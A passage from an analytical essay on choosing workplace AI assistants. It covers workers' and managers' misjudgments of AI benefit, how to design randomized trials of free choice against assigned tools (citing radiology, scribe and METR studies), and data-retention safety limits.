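Calibration also matters for the choice of assistant. Workers who overrate their unaided work will underrate what any assistant adds, and will gain less from a more accurate one because they keep overruling it. The programmers in the METR trial made the opposite error and overrated the AI. Which error a worker makes probably depends on the job, and possibly on whether the AI saves effort. The face-judgers still had to look at the photograph and move a slider, so the AI made their judgments more accurate without making the task easier.

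Caplin and colleagues cite earlier research in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in under an hour. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, a summary for managers, recommends starting by helping staff understand their own strengths and weaknesses. This advice goes beyond the experiment, which measured calibration but did not try to change it. Still, an employer can offer such training whichever assistant people use. Giving a team 20 past cases with known answers, asking each person how sure they are of each answer they give, and showing them their scores would take an hour.

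### Liking an assistant and working better with it

Workers may prefer an assistant that does not improve their results. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with the help of assistants that look up passages in a collection of documents before replying. The assistants used models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models with more parameters are usually more capable and more expensive to run. People did clearly better with the 8-billion model than with the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model brought no statistically significant further gain. Participants still rated the 70-billion model highest for helpfulness, usability and reliability.

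The participants' preference for the biggest model did them no harm, and a larger study might have found that the model helped slightly. But an employer who followed their ratings would pay for it even though the results did not support those ratings. People who had used language models more got no better results with any of the three models, which should make an employer cautious about letting the office enthusiast choose for everybody.

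Light editing, another possible sign that an assistant suits a worker, is just as hard to interpret. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor changes at most. The survey found no consistent relation between how much people edited and how much time they said they had saved. Light editing can mean that the output was good, that the task did not matter much, or that nobody checked. The consultants with GPT-4 had a coherent answer, and little in it would have prompted them to edit.

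Workers tend to notice saved effort much more readily than missed errors. They feel the saved effort immediately, but someone else usually discovers a missed error later, and often nobody traces it back to the assistant. A worker's praise is therefore fairly good evidence that an assistant is pleasant to use but rather weak evidence about the quality of the work, unless errors in that job show up at once, as they do when a spreadsheet formula fails to run.

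### What managers can predict

Unlike workers, managers can observe many people doing similar jobs. Many employers use what they see to assign assistants by job title or seniority. For example, they may give assistants to juniors, who have the most to learn, or to seniors, whose time costs the most. Both policies assume that seniority predicts who gains from an assistant, and that assumption can be tested.

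The most careful test is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). It used results from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays for 15 diagnostic tasks, with and without predictions from an image-reading AI system. The radiologists first trained on the system and saw examples of its predictions. They estimated the probability of each finding, and their error was the distance between that estimate and the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100. A radiologist's gain is how much this error falls when the AI's predictions are available.

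With AI, some radiologists' errors fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3, compared with errors of about 6 to 14 points without it. To see how much a perfect predictor could achieve, the researchers split the radiologists into those who turned out to gain more than the median and those who gained less. Errors fell by 0.47 points on average in the first group and rose by 0.36 in the second. A hospital that knew in advance which group each radiologist belonged to would have had good reason to give the AI only to the first group.

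The researchers then tried to predict the split from three things a hospital does know: a radiologist's years of experience, whether they specialized in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of the three predicted it, and neither did all three combined. The half of radiologists predicted to benefit less by the combined model gained 0.09 points and the half predicted to benefit more gained 0.07, a difference well within chance. A radiologist's error rate without AI did not reliably predict the gain either.

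The AI's accuracy did matter. Radiologists gained more where the AI's errors were smaller, both across all diagnoses combined and for half of the diagnoses when each was analyzed separately. An organization can get this kind of information. Finding out that an assistant is poor at one type of document is much easier than guessing which of forty people will use it well, and the finding helps all forty.

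Other studies of AI in radiology give little evidence that seniority predicts who benefits. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review that pooled studies of three-dimensional breast imaging, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with AI. Another 2026 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that juniors working with AI did worse than seniors working with AI after adjusting for the type of scan. But seniors were presumably more accurate without AI too, so this comparison doesn't show who gained more. The main evidence on the other side is a 2023 experiment, *The virtual reference radiologist*, in which correct diagnoses rose from 181 to 188 out of 240 with AI and the least experienced radiologists improved most. However, a gain of seven diagnoses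 could be due to chance, and because the unassisted session always came first, practice may account for some of it.

Outside medicine, the programmers in the METR trial lost more time when using AI on the kinds of task they had done often before. One of them estimated that AI saved three hours on a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when somebody changes code) because they had never written one. A senior programmer can be an expert at one task and a novice at the next. Assigning assistants by job title misses that difference, and it is the worker who knows which tasks are unfamiliar.

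#### The worst performers improve anyway

The evidence that AI helps weak performers most is stronger than the evidence that it helps juniors most. Caplin and colleagues found that weak performers gained most with the face photographs. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found the same among 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two models from 2024. By their estimate, AI reduced the spread in people's performance by 59%. Part of that reduction is a ceiling effect, since people who already get most of the questions right have little room to improve.

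A manager who looks for this pattern in the office will nearly always find it, even if the assistant is useless. Suppose call-centre staff average 70 on a quality score, and a manager gives an assistant to the ten people who scored worst in March, who averaged 60. Some of them are weaker workers, and others had a bad month. If bad luck explains 40% of their shortfall, they would average 64 in April without any help, and the manager would wrongly credit the assistant with the four-point gain. Similarly, the top scorers in March would slip in April, and the assistant would seem to have made them worse.

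Measuring skill and gain on the same cases can make weaker workers appear to benefit more from an assistant than they do. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists this way, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring a gain of about a third of a point, and the relation was highly significant. When they measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, it was no longer significant. A manager can do the same by choosing people on their March scores, then measuring their gain from April, without the assistant, to May, with it. The pattern can be real, since Caplin and colleagues also measured skill and gain on different photographs, and weaker people still gained more. But it seems to depend on the task, and their task, guessing a stranger's age, is very different from reading an X-ray.

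#### Good alone, good with AI

Even an accurate ranking of staff by solo ability becomes less useful once they start using AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability alone and ability with AI separately, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, but it was 0.64 in a subgroup that answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a better measure of solo ability. Solo ability accounts for about 12% of the differences in performance with AI at the lower correlation and about 41% at the higher one. The people who do best alone would probably still rank near the top with AI, but in a somewhat different order.

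How well people inferred what information the model had and what it still needed did predict their success with AI, but not their success alone. Riedl and Weidmann measured this skill by having language models rate people's prompts. Good prompts may simply produce good answers, whatever the person was thinking, and they say they cannot rule this out. Either way, a performance review from before the company had AI would not have recorded this skill. The researchers also decline to rank individuals because three questions are too few, and a manager who watches someone try an assistant for an afternoon has hardly more evidence.

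#### Forecasts from a distance

An executive who approves an assistant for 5,000 people usually knows neither the people nor their tasks, and relies on general knowledge of the technology. The nearest equivalents in the METR trial were 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who read a detailed description of the study and were paid according to how accurately they forecast its result. The economists expected AI to make the programmers 39% faster, the specialists expected 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. AI made the programmers slower, so all three groups were wrong, and the economists and specialists were further off than the programmers.

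However, these experts were forecasting an average for people they did not know, and a team leader knows the team. METR's 2026 survey report recommends that future surveys question managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded and less biased answers than the people doing the work. The survey did not test this by comparing managers' answers with measured results.

Managers may judge better on some points, because they have no stake in having felt productive and they see the returned invoice and the complaint. But they mostly see output, which can rise without any useful result. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports on a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release proportionally more new software. A manager who counted code would have rated the tools too highly, much as the programmers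 did when they relied on how the work felt. Managers seldom see the task itself, such as which clause took an hour to check or which part of the report the assistant wrote. They can therefore tell that one person's results improved after the assistant arrived and another's did not, but not why.

### Whether AI helps, and which assistant helps more

Nearly everything so far addresses whether AI helps a given worker. An employer choosing an assistant, or deciding whether to let the worker choose, needs to know which of two assistants helps that worker more. This question is harder, and knowing whether AI helps the worker does not answer it.

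If a worker gains *a* from assistant A and *b* from assistant B, fit depends on *a* − *b*, so the case for worker choice depends on how much that difference varies across workers. The studies of programmers, consultants and radiologists each estimate something like *a*. If gains from each assistant have the same standard deviation *s* across workers, and the two gains have correlation *r*, the standard deviation of *a* − *b* is *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)), which shrinks towards zero as *r* approaches 1.

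In an invented example, workers' gains from each assistant vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes a day, and A beats B by 5 minutes on average. If *r*, the correlation between workers' gains from the two assistants, is 0.9, the difference in gains has a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes, and B is better for roughly one worker in eight. If *r* is 0.2, the standard deviation is nearly 13 minutes, and B is better for about one in three. Giving everyone A is nearly right in the first case, but in the second someone has to work out who needs B. A study of A alone could not show which case applies, because the spread of gains from A is the same in both.

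There is some evidence that *r* is high, at least for chatbots. Riedl and Weidmann found that people's skill at working with AI was much the same on questions the model could solve alone and on questions it could not, which looks like a general skill that would carry over between products. They also found that neither GPT-4o nor Llama was better suited to people of a particular ability. However, each person worked with only one of the two models, so the study did not measure anyone's *a* − *b*. Both models were also plain chatbots. A worker's habits probably matter more in choosing between an assistant inside the word processor and an agent that runs from a command line, and *r* could be much lower there.

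The average difference between assistants varies widely across settings. Working alone, GPT-4o answered 71% of Riedl and Weidmann's questions correctly and Llama answered 39%, a gap of 32 points. When people worked with the models, the gap fell to about six points. People made up for the weaker model's mistakes often enough that a buyer relying on test scores would have badly overestimated the better model's advantage.

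A recent pilot suggests the opposite. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to speed up the same program, a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One likely reason for the contrast is that the model did a larger share of the work in this pilot. A person can often catch a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but depends more on the model's abilities during several hours of technical work. The pilot covers a single task and compares averages, so it cannot show whether some participants would have done better with the older model. Microsoft's comparison of two coding tools is another of the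 few tests of this kind.

If experience, specialty and earlier use of AI cannot predict a radiologist's gain from one system, they are unlikely to predict which of two systems suits that radiologist better, because the difference between two gains is usually smaller than either gain and carries the measurement error of both. An employer that assigns Copilot to finance and Claude to legal based on job titles is therefore relying on a harder prediction than the one that failed in these studies. Differences between the two departments' tasks may still justify the assignment, provided somebody has tested the assistants on those tasks.

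Workers who misjudge how much AI helps them may still judge correctly which assistant is better. A programmer who believes that AI cuts task time by 20% when it adds 19% may be wrong by the same amount about every assistant, and the error then cancels out in a comparison. The METR trial did not test this, because it did not ask programmers to rank tools and then time their work with each. Errors that favour one product do not cancel, and they are likely to come from ease and polish, because assistants differ in both. An assistant that writes smoothly and rarely asks questions will tend to make a better impression than one that stops to say that the figures don't add up.

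Familiarity can also mislead workers. In the METR trial, programmers with less than 50 hours on Cursor showed little sign of improving with practice. Results beyond that point looked better, but there were too few to trust. If some tools take that long to learn, a worker who tries a new assistant for a week may go back to the old one too soon.

So the most specific part of a worker's opinion is usually the most useful. A worker who says "I prefer Gemini" may be making any of these errors. If the worker says "Copilot drops the footnotes when I ask it to shorten a contract, and Gemini keeps them", a colleague can check the claim in ten minutes with three contracts, because it identifies a task and a fault. Likewise, a manager who believes that the junior analysts need a different assistant from the senior ones should be able to name the task on which the difference would show.

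## Running a trial of free choice against assignment

An employer that already lets its staff choose can't tell from its records how workers would do with the assistant they didn't choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers assistants A and B. The 60% of workers who choose A save 30 minutes a day on average, and the 40% who choose B save 20. A selection effect could produce that 10-minute gap by itself. If people who write a lot of routine email tend to choose A, and email is easy to speed up, they might save more time than their colleagues with either assistant. Moving the B users to A could therefore help them or hurt them.

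### How much self-selection distorts a comparison

Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, measured a selection effect. They gave 445 psychology students a short training session in either algebra or vocabulary and then tested everyone on both. They randomly selected 235 students to be assigned a session by lot and let the other 210 pick their own. Among the students assigned by lot, algebra training raised the mathematics score by 4.01 points out of 18. Among those who chose, it seemed to raise the score by 5.01 points, or 25% more. For vocabulary, the effect among choosers was 9% too large. Students who liked mathematics tended to choose algebra, and they did better on the mathematics test anyway. Both errors were in the expected direction, but with samples this small, the evidence that the two methods differ is only borderline.

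Statistical adjustment can remove much of this bias if someone has measured the right things beforehand. A regression that used the students' earlier answers about their test scores, mathematics anxiety and preferred subject removed 84% of the bias for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary. When Shadish and colleagues adjusted only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, they removed 17% and 30%. Personnel files resemble this shorter list, so a company that wants to learn from its users' records should ask people, before they choose, which tasks fill their day and how they feel about AI.

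Research on AI at work often compares people who chose a tool with people who didn't. A study in *JAMA*, summarized in AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests*, covered 1,809 doctors who adopted AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the note, and 6,772 who did not. The adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled clinic hours. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits cut their note-taking by about three times the average, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*. But these clinicians chose to use it that often, presumably because it suited their patients and their way of working. If a hospital required everyone to do the same, reluctant colleagues might save much less time.

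The same problem can arise within one person's work. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that emergency physicians at Stanford decided patient by patient whether to switch the scribe on. If a physician uses it for sprained ankles and leaves it off for strokes, the notes written with the scribe will take less time even if the software does nothing useful.

### Designing the trial

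The company should choose one main outcome before the trial starts and measure it from records. Workers' own estimates aren't reliable enough, since METR's programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. On a support desk, the outcome might be the number of cases closed and not reopened within a week. A company that instead compares ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical assistants.

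The company must then decide whether to randomize individual workers or groups. Workers share documents, tips and customers, so one worker's assistant can affect a colleague's results. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes a registered trial in which a large technology firm randomized customers together with its sales and support staff, so that every employee a customer spoke to was in the same group. Otherwise, some customers would have spoken to salespeople both with and without AI, making the groups harder to compare. Randomizing whole teams also prevents this but takes more workers, because teammates' results tend to be similar. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many workers as one that randomizes individuals.

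The trial should run long enough for people to get past the awkward first weeks with a new tool, but end before updates change the tool substantially. Two months is a reasonable compromise for a chatbot or a scribe. Synology found that the models' makers shipped significant updates even during its four-week test.

A computer should assign workers to groups at random, because a manager who picks "a fair mix" will tend to give the new assistant to the people who want it. The company should also count everyone in their assigned group, including those who never opened the assistant. Dropping the non-users brings back the selection effect, because the people who kept using the assistant are the ones it suited.

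If several models can run behind the same screen, the company can hide which one each worker has. It can't hide the difference between products that look different, but it can still keep the people judging the work from knowing which product was used. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), an experiment with AI-drafted feedback on university homework, three course experts who had not taken part compared pairs of feedback from the two groups in random order. In a practice round, at least two of the three agreed on 9 of 10 pairs, which suggests their judgments were consistent enough to use.

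Without a quality check of this kind, a trial will favor an assistant that produces poor work quickly. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports on a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which AI scribes' notes scored lower than human ones in all ten areas assessed, with the widest gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

### Synology's blind test

Synology ran its four-week test inside its own office software, where staff around the world used AI to improve email drafts, check grammar and translate sales decks. The company randomly rotated Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and collected 147 responses through short weekly surveys.

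Claude, Grok and GPT finished within a few hundredths of a point on a combined quality score. GPT came out just ahead of Claude but drew considerably more negative comments. Claude led on accuracy and depth, and Grok led on following instructions without repeated attempts. Gemini did not lead on any measure, which Synology attributes to its being the oldest model in the test. The models differed much more clearly in cost than in quality, with Claude costing more than twice as much as Gemini or GPT.

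Random assignment and hidden model names make this better evidence than an ordinary staff poll, but it is still weak. With 147 responses, each model got about 37. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be nearly half a point, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Staff also used the models for whatever work they had that week, and the test measured only their opinions. Synology sells the software it ran the test in, though it has no obvious reason to prefer one of the four models.

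The published results are averages, so they can't show whether particular employees consistently did better with particular models, which is what matters for worker choice. Individual scores could hardly have shown this either, because each employee spent only one week with each model, and a high score for Claude might mean only that the employee had an easy week. Giving people each model twice would separate a good match from an easy week. The test does suggest that a company whose staff mostly edit email could assign the cheapest of the leading models without much loss. Nobody in the test chose their own model, so it can't show what would have happened if they had.

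### The UCLA trial of two AI scribes

Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health ran a larger and stricter comparison, published in *NEJM AI* as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They randomly split 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties into three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a competing scribe called Nabla, and the third carried on as before. They used a computer to balance the groups on time spent on notes, burnout and the number of days a week the physicians saw patients. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. Its main outcome was the change in time spent writing each note, measured from software logs.

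| | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in time per note, against usual care | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Change in reported task load, on a scale of 0 to 400, against usual care | −31.7 | −39.9 |
| Clinically significant errors, on a five-point scale of frequency | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Physicians using Nabla, an AI scribe, cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but the group with no new tool also got 18 seconds faster, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Without a comparison group, a hospital that gave everyone Nabla and compared note times before and after would have credited the software with nearly twice the time it saved.

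The table compares each scribe with no scribe, so it doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX, even though only Nabla's saving is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly. Nabla users spent 7.8% less time per note than DAX users, with a margin of error from 0.1% to 15.5%. Nabla was probably faster, but the difference could be trivial.

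The physicians could hardly have told which assistant saved more time. Those with DAX reported at least as much relief from their workload as those with Nabla, although the logs showed that DAX saved almost no time. A hospital that chose by survey would have rated the two about equal.

Physicians in both groups used the scribe in about a third of visits, so the 9.5% is the effect of giving physicians Nabla and letting them choose when to use it. If the whole saving came from the visits where they used it, they saved nearly 80 seconds on each of those notes. That saving would not carry over to the other visits, because physicians used the scribe where they expected it to help. The participants also volunteered through department emails and referrals from their leaders, and the trial took place at one medical centre, so they may have been keener on AI than most physicians.

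The UCLA trial shows what happens when an organization assigns physicians Nabla or DAX. To show an employer what choice adds, it would have needed another group of physicians who could pick either scribe.

### Randomizing who gets to choose

Medical researchers have a design that includes this group, because patients, too, often care which treatment they get. It is called the two-stage or doubly randomized preference trial, and *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) credits it to the statistician Gerta Rücker, who proposed it in 1989. A company would first split its workers at random into a group that will choose and a group that won't. Workers in the choosing group would pick A or B, and the company would randomly assign A or B to each worker in the other group. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out that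 nobody can honestly be assigned at random and left to choose at the same time, so the design assigns some people and lets others choose.

Suppose the invented company runs such a trial. In the choosing group, 60% of workers pick A and save 30 minutes a day, and 40% pick B and save 20, so the group saves an average of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 minutes. Workers assigned A save an average of 24 minutes, and workers assigned B save 18.

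Because chance formed the groups, about 60% of the workers assigned A would have picked A if anyone had asked them, and 40% would have picked B. The first 60% should save 30 minutes, as their counterparts in the choosing group do. Call the saving of the other 40% *x*. Then

24 = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × *x*, so *x* = 15.

The same reasoning gives *y*, the saving of workers who would have picked A but were assigned B:

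18 = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × *y*, so *y* ≈ 16.7.

| | Would pick A (60%) | Would pick B (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 30, using A | 20, using B | 26 |
| Assigned A | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Assigned B | 16.7 | 20 | 18 |

Letting workers choose saves an average of 2 minutes a day more per worker than giving everyone A, the best single assistant. The whole gain comes from the 40% who pick B, because those who pick A have it under either policy. They save 20 minutes with B and would save 15 with A, so the average gain is 0.4 × (20 − 15) = 2 minutes. The company that moved its B users to A because A users saved 10 minutes more would have reduced each one's savings by 5 minutes a day.

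Now suppose that workers assigned A had saved 28 minutes on average and that everything else stayed the same. Then 28 = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × *x*, so the workers who picked B would have saved 25 minutes with A, 5 more than they saved with B. Free choice would save 2 minutes less on average than assigning A. The company's user records would be identical in the two cases, with A users averaging 30 and B users averaging 20, so the company could tell the cases apart only from the results of the assigned group.

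Medical papers usually report a slightly different measure, the preference effect, which is the average gain from getting the treatment one prefers instead of the other one. In the first case, people who prefer A gain 13.3 minutes and people who prefer B gain 5, so the preference effect is about 9.2 minutes. In the second case it is still positive, at about 4.2 minutes, even though choice does worse than assignment. The calculation assumes a worker is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong assistant, but a sensible employer would assign the better assistant to everyone. An employer who reads that preferences matter in trials should therefore look for a comparison between choice and the best single option.

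### What can go wrong with it

The figures of 15 and 16.7 depend on the assumption that a tool works equally well whether a worker chose it or was assigned it. People may try harder with a tool they picked. Suppose that workers who prefer A save 30 minutes when they choose it but only 28 when the company assigns it. Then 24 = 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × *x*, and *x* is 18 instead of 15. Choice still has a 2-minute advantage, because that figure comes from directly comparing two random groups. But more than half of the advantage would now come from the pleasure of choosing, and that part might fade as the novelty wears off.

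Medical evidence on this is mixed. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008), a review in the *BMJ*, pooled eight trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder pain, with 1,594 patients. Every patient got a treatment by lot, and those who happened to get the one they preferred did better than those who got the other by 0.15 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. If savings vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, that would be about 4.6 minutes, more than the 2 minutes at stake in the example. But patients knew which treatment they had and reported their own pain, so enthusiasm could have affected the results more than it would affect a count of closed cases. A company can check the assumption itself by asking every worker for a favourite before the first draw, then comparing people who wanted A and chose it with people who wanted A and got it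 by lot.

Some workers will have no preference. In a trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding that Walter and colleagues reanalysed, 90 of the 130 women offered a choice expressed no preference. The estimated preference effect was 0.93 points on a bleeding score, with a standard error of 6.64, so it is almost uninformative. The leaflet had invited women to speak up if they felt "strongly", and Walter and colleagues suspect that this put off those with milder views. They recommend letting people say they don't mind, then assigning them at random and including them in the analysis, without pressing them to choose.

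Others will refuse their assignment. Chen and Wang (2023), in *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, found six such trials in mental health, where 28.7% of assigned patients dropped out, against 18.3% of those who chose. An office worker who dislikes the assigned assistant is more likely to stay in the trial and secretly use another one on a phone than to drop out. The company's comparison then still measures what assignment achieves in practice, including this rule-breaking, but the calculations behind *x* and *y* are no longer valid.

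The effect can also take time to appear. In one of the six trials, on panic disorder, the preference effect was 0.04 standard deviations just after treatment and 0.35 two years later. Six trials of 35 to 500 participants each are too few to tell whether this delay is typical.

### How many workers it takes

The largest obstacle is the number of workers the trial needs. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs 16 × *s*² ÷ *d*² workers, where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the time saved per day has a standard deviation of 30 minutes across workers, detecting a 2-minute difference takes 16 × 900 ÷ 4 = 3,600 workers in each group. A trial with one group that chooses its assistant, one assigned assistant A and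 one assigned assistant B would need 10,800 workers.

The size of the trial also depends heavily on the share of workers who prefer the less popular assistant. *Preference Design*, an online guide to planning these trials, advises estimating that share from earlier research, a small pilot or an educated guess. If only 10% of the company's staff wanted B and each saved 5 minutes by having it, choice would save an average of half a minute per worker, and the trial would need 57,600 people in each group. A one-question poll can therefore show in advance that a trial isn't feasible. It may also show that who chooses hardly matters, because nearly everyone would pick the assistant the company was going to assign.

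A company that has already settled on A as its default can drop the B group and compare choice with A alone, which takes 7,200 workers. It can run a smaller trial because free choice changes the assistant only for workers who want B. The company asks everyone which assistant they prefer, gives A to those who want A, and randomly assigns A or B to those who want B. The difference to detect among the workers who want B is 5 minutes instead of 2, so the trial needs 576 of them on each side, or 1,152 in all. If 40% of staff want B, the company has to ask 2,880 people. Nobody has a reason to lie about their preference, since workers can get B only by asking for it, and those who ask have an even chance.

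Some of the workers who wanted B and got A will go back to B. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026), a statistical paper on trials that first ask participants for their favourite, shows how to adjust for this, provided that anyone who abandons the assigned option returns to the favourite and not to a third product. In the simplest case, if 80% of them stick with A and the two groups differ by 4 minutes on average, those who switched lost an average of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 minutes. The result applies only to workers willing to switch, so it excludes the most devoted B users, who may also be the ones B suits best.

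### What a smaller firm can do

With 200 staff, a comparison of choice and assignment can reliably detect only differences of about 12 minutes a day or more. Missing smaller differences may not matter much. Saving two minutes a day across 50 people comes to 100 minutes a day, which may not cover the cost of managing a second contract, let alone a trial. A small firm mostly needs to find out whether one of the assistants is bad, or much better than the other for some of its staff.

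A firm can run the trial with fewer workers if it adjusts for their earlier results. If each worker's results in the month before the trial have a correlation of 0.8 with their results during it, this adjustment cuts the number needed by 64%, from 3,600 per group to about 1,300.

The number of people a trial needs falls further if everyone tries both assistants, because the firm can then compare workers with themselves. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, did this at Duke University with 160 clinicians, half starting with each of two scribes and later switching to the other. The clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day on notes with one scribe than with the other (margin of error 1.50 to 4.87), and were also more satisfied with it. If the difference between the time a worker saves with A and with B has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, such a trial needs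 about 450 people to detect an average difference of 2 minutes, and about 110 to detect one of 4.

The order in which people try the tools can affect how they rate them. In *Comparative Evaluation of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Tools in Emergency Care* (2026), 18 emergency physicians used DAX and a scribe called Abridge for alternating three-week periods. Their median score for likelihood to recommend was 9 for DAX and 7.5 for Abridge, but most of the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which tool came first. Starting half the staff on each assistant makes it possible to detect this effect, though 18 people are too few to correct for it with much confidence.

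A swap also makes it easy to test how well workers choose. Once the staff have used both assistants, the firm lets them pick one and checks whether the people who picked B work better with it. It should check this in a further round with both assistants, so that a lucky month with B doesn't count in B's favour. Because these workers have already tried both assistants, the results probably overstate how well staff would choose from a list on their first day.

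A firm that has already decided to buy one assistant can still learn whether it works by introducing it in stages. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22, according to its article *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. The waves started at different times, and clinicians still waiting served as the comparison. Consultant360 reported that the clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation, with no loss of note quality. Sixty-six people were enough because the effect was about ten times the 2 minutes in the example.

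Firms could also pool their results. No single pain trial in the *BMJ* review was big enough to show much about preferences, and the reviewers could combine the trials only because each had recorded what patients wanted before randomly assigning treatments. If twenty firms of 150 people asked the same question about preferences beforehand and measured the same outcome, they would have 3,000 workers in total.

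## Setting the safety limits for every permitted assistant

A trial that compares assistants on speed and quality will almost always miss a rare, serious accident. Suppose an assistant exposes customer records once in every 5,000 worker-years. Two hundred workers using it for two months make up about 33 worker-years, so the trial has less than a 1% chance of including such an accident. A company that then gave the assistant to 10,000 people should expect two such accidents a year. To set safety limits, an employer has to work out how harm could happen and look at cases where it did.

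Workers are badly placed to set these limits, mainly because other people bear most of the loss. Say a note-taking app saves a worker time worth $4,000 a year, but each year has one chance in 1,000 of exposing customer records at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, which is more than the time saved is worth. But a worker who expects to bear 1% of the loss, through a missed bonus or a lost job, faces an expected cost of only $50 a year. The employer has a milder form of the same problem, since customers whose bank or medical details leak suffer losses that never appear in the company's accounts. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 65% of breaches involving shadow AI compromised customers' personal data, against 53% of all breaches.

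Even a conscientious worker can't tell from a chat window how long the provider stores the text, or how well a small supplier protects the access it holds. The organization can find out once for everyone and then apply the same conditions to every assistant. These conditions can leave workers plenty of choice. For example, a company could require providers to delete text within 30 days and let people use any assistant that meets the requirement.

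### Text that the provider keeps

When a worker pastes a document into an assistant, the text normally goes to the provider's servers. The provider may delete it at once, store it for weeks or use it to train later models, depending on the contract and sometimes on a setting. Stored text can leak, and the provider's staff or a court may read it.

In spring 2023 Samsung found that engineers had put internal source code into ChatGPT, and in May it barred staff from using such tools on company devices. According to Korean press reports, its chip division had begun to allow ChatGPT only weeks before. The engineers apparently had permission to use the product, but no effective limit on what they could put into it. Vendors of the main chatbots now usually promise not to train on business customers' text, so a company can avoid part of Samsung's problem by approving a version with that promise.

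However, storage terms can change when a provider adds a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and GitHub offered it in Copilot the same day. GitHub (2026) noted that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, requires data retention because Anthropic runs safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use) on what people send. A developer choosing between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 within the same approved product was therefore also choosing between two storage policies.

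Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the data handling, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from this class of models for at least 30 days. The company says it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases and does not train on them, The Free Press Journal reported. One worry was that data flagged by the monitoring could reach a rival company, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Anthropic competes in coding assistants with Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

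At the same time, Microsoft was promoting Fable 5 to customers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The two decisions are compatible, since each customer judges the risk to its own data. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, because it was already steering staff away from Claude and told them to use its own alternatives. But it left other companies' models available, which suggests that the storage terms mattered. It had also barred staff from using a single product before, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

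On 12 June, days after the restriction, GitHub suspended Fable 5 for every Copilot user following an announcement by Anthropic, but kept the other Claude models running. It is unclear whether Microsoft's lawyers ever finished their review or cleared the model for staff.

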